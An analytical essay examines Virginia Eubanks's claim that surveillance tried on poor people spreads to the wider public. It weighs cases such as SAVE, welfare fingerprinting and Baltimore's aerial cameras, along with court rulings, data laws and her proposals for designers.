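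It is harder to find anything that carried over from warehouse scanners to office monitoring software. The scanners record parcels, while the software typically records keystrokes, mouse movements or screenshots. It is also doubtful that warehouse monitoring came first, since employers were already counting office clerks' keystrokes in the 1980s. Those clerks were mostly women in low-paid jobs, so the practice did begin among low-ranking office workers. But the idea that managers should measure everything spread more clearly than any system did, and remote work during the pandemic gave managers a separate reason to buy the software.

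### Systems that stopped

Welfare fingerprinting spread at first but was later cut back. Los Angeles County began fingerprinting applicants for general relief, its aid for poor adults, in 1991 to catch anyone claiming twice. Texas, California and New York later required fingerprints for food stamps, then dropped the requirement in 2011 and 2012. Critics had argued that it cost a lot, caught few cheats and put off people who were eligible.

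Shortly afterwards, fingerprint scanning did reach the middle class, when Apple put a sensor in the iPhone in 2013. The technology became common while the welfare system that had used it shrank. The dates alone might seem to support Dorothy's prediction, but Apple didn't get the sensor or anybody's fingerprints from a welfare office, and it kept each print on the owner's phone rather than in a government file.

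Baltimore came closer to a real transfer. Persistent Surveillance Systems, a company whose founder had worked on aerial surveillance for the war in Iraq, flew camera planes over the city in 2016 without telling residents. In 2020 it returned for an official six-month trial that covered about 90 percent of the city. The cameras showed each person as little more than a dot, but analysts could follow the dots to and from a crime scene.

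The planes recorded rich neighborhoods along with poor ones, so the system reached the general public within Baltimore, but it didn't become a model for the country. The trial ended in October 2020, the city canceled the contract the following February, and in June 2021 a federal appeals court held that the program violated the Fourth Amendment. The flights had therefore ended for political reasons before the court ruled, although the ruling made them much harder to revive. Both cases suggest that people who object to a trial can win, even where Eubanks would expect little accountability.

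### Tracking that began with customers

Some of today's most detailed surveillance began with better-off people. In 2011 the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of adults in households earning $75,000 or more owned a smartphone, compared with 35 percent of all adults. Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004 and then at other elite universities. The companies that collected location and social media data were less interested in poor people because they wanted customers whom advertisers would pay to reach.

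Phone location data moved in the opposite direction from the one Eubanks predicts, from tracking shoppers to finding migrants. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Department of Homeland Security was buying this data from a commercial broker for immigration and border enforcement.

This supports a rival explanation, that commerce and cheap computing extend surveillance to every class without testing it on the poor first. As sensors and storage get cheaper, a welfare office, a bank and a phone company will each collect more data for its own reasons. If this is right, better-off people should be watched first wherever someone can make money from them, and poor people should be watched first where a government wants to control its spending. Similar systems should also appear in places that share no contracts, databases or laws.

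The rival explanation better accounts for phones, bank cards and office software, which make up most of the surveillance that middle-class people meet each day. It accounts less well for SAVE, because cheap computing made bulk searches affordable but doesn't explain why the government built its citizenship check for voters on a service for immigrants claiming benefits. Function creep explains that well. Eubanks's account is therefore strongest where one government can reuse its own records and legal powers, and weaker where companies sell to the public.

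### How often systems spread

These examples cannot show how often surveillance spreads. SAVE, for instance, is included because it spread. Suppose welfare offices had tried a hundred new systems and five had reached the general public. A book about those five could be accurate, but a reader who relied on it to predict that every system would spread would be wrong about the other 95. The counterexamples have the same problem, since they were chosen because they did not spread.

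A proper count would list all the surveillance systems that public agencies introduced for poor people in some period, including those nobody wrote about, and record what happened to each. It would also need a comparison group. If five percent of welfare systems spread to everyone, but twenty percent of systems that began with business travelers did, then the systems used on business travelers would be a better guide to future surveillance of the general public. Eubanks's essay includes neither count.

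The count would also need an end date. A list for the 1980s and 1990s would include EBT cards, welfare fingerprinting and SAVE. None of the three had reached the general public by the end of 2024, but SAVE had by the end of 2025.

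## What Eubanks proposes, and the objections

A surveillance system that never spreads beyond the welfare office still affects the people who depend on that office. Eubanks thought stronger privacy rights were the wrong goal, although in 2014 most critics of surveillance wanted to use them to protect people.

### From privacy to self-determination

Eubanks wrote in The American Prospect that privacy is a "pipedream" for most people. Her examples are people in crowded neighborhoods, public housing and prisons, and families whom caseworkers visit at home. They might like more personal space, but a campaign to save their privacy would defend something they never had.

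American courts have done little to protect the families in her last example. The Century Foundation describes the case of Rocio Sanchez, who applied for welfare in San Diego in 2000 to support herself and her baby. Nobody suspected Sanchez of anything, but the county inspected every applicant's home. An investigator from the district attorney's office arrived unannounced, searched her home and questioned her about a man's shirt and shoes in the closet, which belonged to her brother. In 2006 a federal appeals court found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, partly because Sanchez had been free to refuse the visit and go without the money.

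Eubanks also bases her argument on what people tell her. She told Jacob Silverman in an interview for *The End of Trust* (2018), a collection from McSweeney's and the digital rights group EFF, that homeless people, people on public assistance and parents under investigation do care about privacy, but that it isn't among their top five concerns. They want to decide how they spend their money, where they live and whether their family stays together. She calls this self-determination and wants it to replace privacy at the center of the debate.

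The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from interviews, not a representative survey. Eubanks also said in the same conversation that people's expectations of privacy depend on their money and power. Someone who has learned that an investigator can open their closet may have stopped asking for privacy but would still value it.

She told Silverman that she doesn't use the word "surveillance" much either, because it makes people picture an officer in a car across the street. She would like them to think about "policing", by which she means putting people into boxes that make them easier to manage. Homeless services and child protection do this as well as the police. "Policing" suits a system like Indiana's, but it makes Dorothy's warning harder to defend. A supermarket that records a middle-class customer's purchases is surveilling her, but it is hardly policing her, because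 it can't take away her food stamps or her children.

### The case for keeping privacy

In the Christmas broadcast that Eubanks criticizes, Snowden defended privacy as a means to something very like self-determination, saying that it lets people determine who they are and who they want to be. American constitutional law also links the two. The Century Foundation explains that, starting in 1965, the Supreme Court developed a right to privacy, sometimes called "personal autonomy", that covers decisions about marriage, contraception and parenthood. The Court removed abortion from that right in 2022, but much of what Eubanks's interviewees want would still count as personal autonomy.

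The New Inquiry's *Privacy for Whom?*, a review of *Automating Inequality* and of Khiara Bridges's *The Poverty of Privacy Rights*, agrees that privacy in practice belongs to people who can pay for it. It concludes that poor people should have it too, which requires less inequality. One of its suggestions is to replace means-tested benefits with payments to everyone, such as a child allowance. An office that pays every family has no reason to ask about a mother's income or her boyfriend. Universal payments would probably protect her better than a rule about who may read her file, because the file would contain much less. But they would also cost far more than helping only the poor.

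Privacy also matters to the politics that Eubanks favors. She told Adler-Bell that when people ask her for a plan to fix these technologies, her real answer is to join social movements and end poverty. Current Affairs' *Why The Left Should Care About Privacy* recalls that in 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr., a leader of one such movement, a letter urging him to kill himself before recordings of his alleged affairs became public. Welfare recipients planning a protest have good reason to keep their plans from the agency that pays them.

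Protecting one of the two goals doesn't always protect the other. Privacy would not have helped Omega Young, because Indiana could have kept her file secret and still cut off her Medicaid. But suppose a government secretly recorded where everybody went and never acted on it. People would go on making their own decisions, and someone who cared only about self-determination would struggle to say what was wrong. Eubanks shows that privacy isn't enough, but she doesn't show that it "is not the problem".

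### Equal protection in court

Eubanks proposes challenging mass surveillance under the Fourteenth Amendment as well as the Fourth. In the Sanchez case, the court asked whether the home visit was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. A Fourteenth Amendment challenge could have let it ask why the county searched welfare applicants' closets when the government doesn't search those of farmers who receive subsidies. Harry Pregerson, a dissenting judge, made that comparison at the time.

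But equal protection cases are hard to win. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police challenged a written test that Black candidates failed at four times the rate of white candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an unequal effect alone doesn't violate the Constitution, and that challengers must show a discriminatory purpose. Under that rule, Chicago could probably defend its traffic cameras despite their unequal effect.

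The same ruling confirms that the Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to give people equal protection. This matters for Eubanks's proposal because the Fourteenth Amendment binds only the states, and the NSA is a federal agency.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973) is a further obstacle for poor people. Families in Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican-American school district, sued over a Texas funding system that gave their schools $356 per pupil while nearby Alamo Heights had $594. The Court ruled against them 5–4, refusing to treat them as a "suspect class", a group whose unequal treatment judges examine most strictly. The lead plaintiff, Demetrio Rodríguez, said that day that "the poor people have lost again," according to Education Week's *After 50 Years, a U.S. Supreme Court Decision on Educational Equity* (2023).

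The decision left open whether poverty could count in other cases. The families had not shown that the system harmed a definable class of poor people, or that any child was getting no education at all. Welfare applicants might have a stronger case on both points, since an income limit defines them and those who refuse to share their data get no benefits. But in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) the Court wrote more broadly that poverty alone does not make a group a suspect class. An agency that monitors poor people therefore usually needs only a rational reason, and preventing fraud is an easy reason to give.

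Claims about race have a better chance in court. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) ruled against New York's stop-and-frisk program. Eubanks's essay, published five months later, mentions the practice but not the case. Police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88 percent led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

| | Share of residents, 2010 | Share of stops | Stops in which police seized a weapon |
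|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23% | 52% | 1.0% |
| Hispanic | 29% | 31% | 1.1% |
| White | 33% | 10% | 1.4% |

Figures like these alone would not have been enough under *Washington v. Davis*. But Scheindlin also had evidence of intent, because commanders had told officers to stop "the right people", which in practice meant young Black and Hispanic men. She found the city liable under both amendments, ordered changes and appointed a monitor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. An appeals court suspended her orders that fall, and the next mayor dropped the city's appeal, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

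The challengers in *Floyd* had an easier case to make than most people challenging digital surveillance would. They knew that police had stopped them, and officers were supposed to fill in a form after every stop. People whose data an agency searches seldom know it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency had intercepted their messages or was about to.

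Legislators can act without proof of intent. Since 2016, Santa Clara County in California has required public debate before the sheriff acquires surveillance technology, according to another article in the EFF collection. After one such debate, the county's elected supervisors put a hold on using face recognition with officers' body cameras. A similar rule for welfare offices would bring some of the missing accountability to what Eubanks calls low rights environments.

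### Resistance and opting out

People also resist surveillance without going to court. Eubanks's essay quotes the political scientist John Gilliom, who says that some people will always try to trick the system. His examples are a student with a fake ID, a middle-class family that hides some cash income from the tax office and a food-stamp recipient who hides an extra roommate. Gilliom thinks something so common is more than cheating and calls it resistance. He had earlier interviewed 50 mothers on welfare in rural Appalachia. One of them, Mary, compared being on welfare to prison, with someone always watching like a guard.

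"Resistance" describes how these mothers felt about the rules better than what their evasions achieved. A woman who hides a roommate may keep her food stamps, but the rule stays in place, and she risks losing her benefits and being prosecuted. The family with the hidden cash has better legal protection. The New Inquiry notes that people suspected of tax fraud have full Fourth Amendment rights, which courts have largely denied to people suspected of welfare fraud.

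Gilliom also thought that going offline might become fashionable. Eubanks replies that people who need benefits don't have that option. A better-designed application would help them more. She told UVA Data Points that New York's online form for food stamps had about 20 screens of personal questions, and a button at the end sent all the answers to the state before applicants knew whether they qualified. A Chicago organization called mRelief built an alternative for California that keeps the answers anonymous while it checks whether the person is likely to qualify, and only then asks whether to release them. Applicants must still give up their data to get food stamps, but they can first find out whether they are likely to qualify.

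### What became of the 2014 measures

Eubanks looked abroad for models, above all to Brazil's proposed "Internet Constitution", the Marco Civil da Internet. President Dilma Rousseff signed it in April 2014. The law protects free expression, personal data and the equal treatment of internet traffic, much as Eubanks had hoped. The government also dropped a plan for national data centers that had worried her. But the law also requires companies to store data about nearly every Brazilian who goes online, so that courts can demand it. Internet providers must keep records of customers' connections for a year, and commercial websites and apps must keep access logs for six months. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court weakened another part of the law, which had shielded platforms from liability for users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order.

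The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. The regulation limits the reuse of data for new purposes, which should restrain function creep, although governments can pass laws that allow such reuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of the rules.

One of the clearest victories for poor Europeans came in February 2020, when a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that searched linked government records for signs of benefit fraud and that Dutch authorities had used in poor neighborhoods. The court relied on an older law, the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life. Eubanks had wanted a defense based on human rights, and in this case the right to privacy provided it.

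Her essay also discussed making companies liable for insecure software. Amelia Andersdotter, then a member of the European Parliament, suggested that they should have to disclose security flaws, pay for the damage and help users fix the problem. The EU has since passed a version of all three:

- Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting.
- From December 2027, they must also provide security updates.
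- A new liability directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data caused by defective software sold after December 9, 2026. A breach of privacy or an act of discrimination isn't enough for a claim.

In the United States, the Biden administration asked Congress for a software liability law in 2023, but Congress didn't pass one during Biden's term.

Eubanks had doubts about liability from the start. She asked who would enforce the standards if companies and governments were already undermining security, and pointed out that the NSA was spending $250 million a year to make commercial software more "exploitable". The European rules haven't settled this. Companies must send government agencies a first warning within 24 hours, often before a fix exists, and security experts objected in 2023 that intelligence services could misuse the reports. Secure software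 also wouldn't have helped Dorothy, because her caseworker was an authorized user.

### "You're next" and self-interest

Dorothy's warning has a moral weakness, because the only reason it gives middle-class people to care about surveillance of the poor is that they may face it themselves. If her caseworker's questions wronged her, they did so even if no one else ever has to answer them. The appeal to self-interest can also fail to persuade, since it gives a US-born voter whom SAVE is unlikely to flag no reason to worry about naturalized citizens. The New Inquiry describes a similar trade-off in universal arguments about privacy, which attract more supporters but hide who suffers most.

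Eubanks's essay takes two positions on why people should care about government surveillance. Near the end she writes that they should care about surveillance of any kind, not only when it is aimed at them. Three sentences later she repeats Dorothy's warning. In 2019 she told UVA Data Points that she wasn't doing the work to warn the middle class, which fits the first position better.

In the EFF interview, Eubanks offered another basis for solidarity. She said that 51 percent of Americans will fall below the poverty line between the ages of 20 and 64, and that two thirds will use a means-tested program. This argument doesn't depend on technology spreading beyond the welfare system, because people enter that system themselves when they lose a job or get sick. It still appeals to self-interest, but the risk it describes is real for most people.

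Other people's self-interest can also help the poor. Opponents of Indiana's automated system first held town halls where recipients described what had happened to them, then took journalists to meet more recipients. Eubanks says the campaign succeeded partly because the system had started to affect people's grandparents, who were on Medicaid in nursing homes. The state then abandoned the system for everyone, including applicants whose treatment had previously troubled few outsiders.

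### Two questions for designers

Eubanks has also written what she calls a "little bit silly" Hippocratic oath for people who design data systems. As she put it to Adler-Bell, they should ask themselves two questions, and stop if the answer to either is no:

1. Does the tool increase the self-determination of poor people?
2. Could they use it if it were aimed at anyone but poor and working people?

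The mRelief app passes both tests. A caseworker who goes through EBT records to ask why a client shops at the corner store fails both, since few bank customers would accept that from their bank.

Child protection is a harder case. An investigation almost always reduces parents' control over their family, so a strict reading of the first question would rule out even a tool that reliably found children in danger. Eubanks thinks the state has a duty to protect such children, so the question needs to cover the child's interests as well as the parents'.

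A government can pass the second question by watching everyone. SAVE would have done badly on that question when it checked only immigrants, but does better now that it also checks US-born voters. The question tests whether a system treats people equally, not whether anyone should be under surveillance, so designers need to ask the first question too.

Designers also lose control of what they build. Eubanks asked the academics who designed Allegheny County's screening tool what they would do if a new administration used it to rate every family and take children away. They told her they would try to get a contract clause that gave them the right to say something about it. She asked whether they could install a kill switch.
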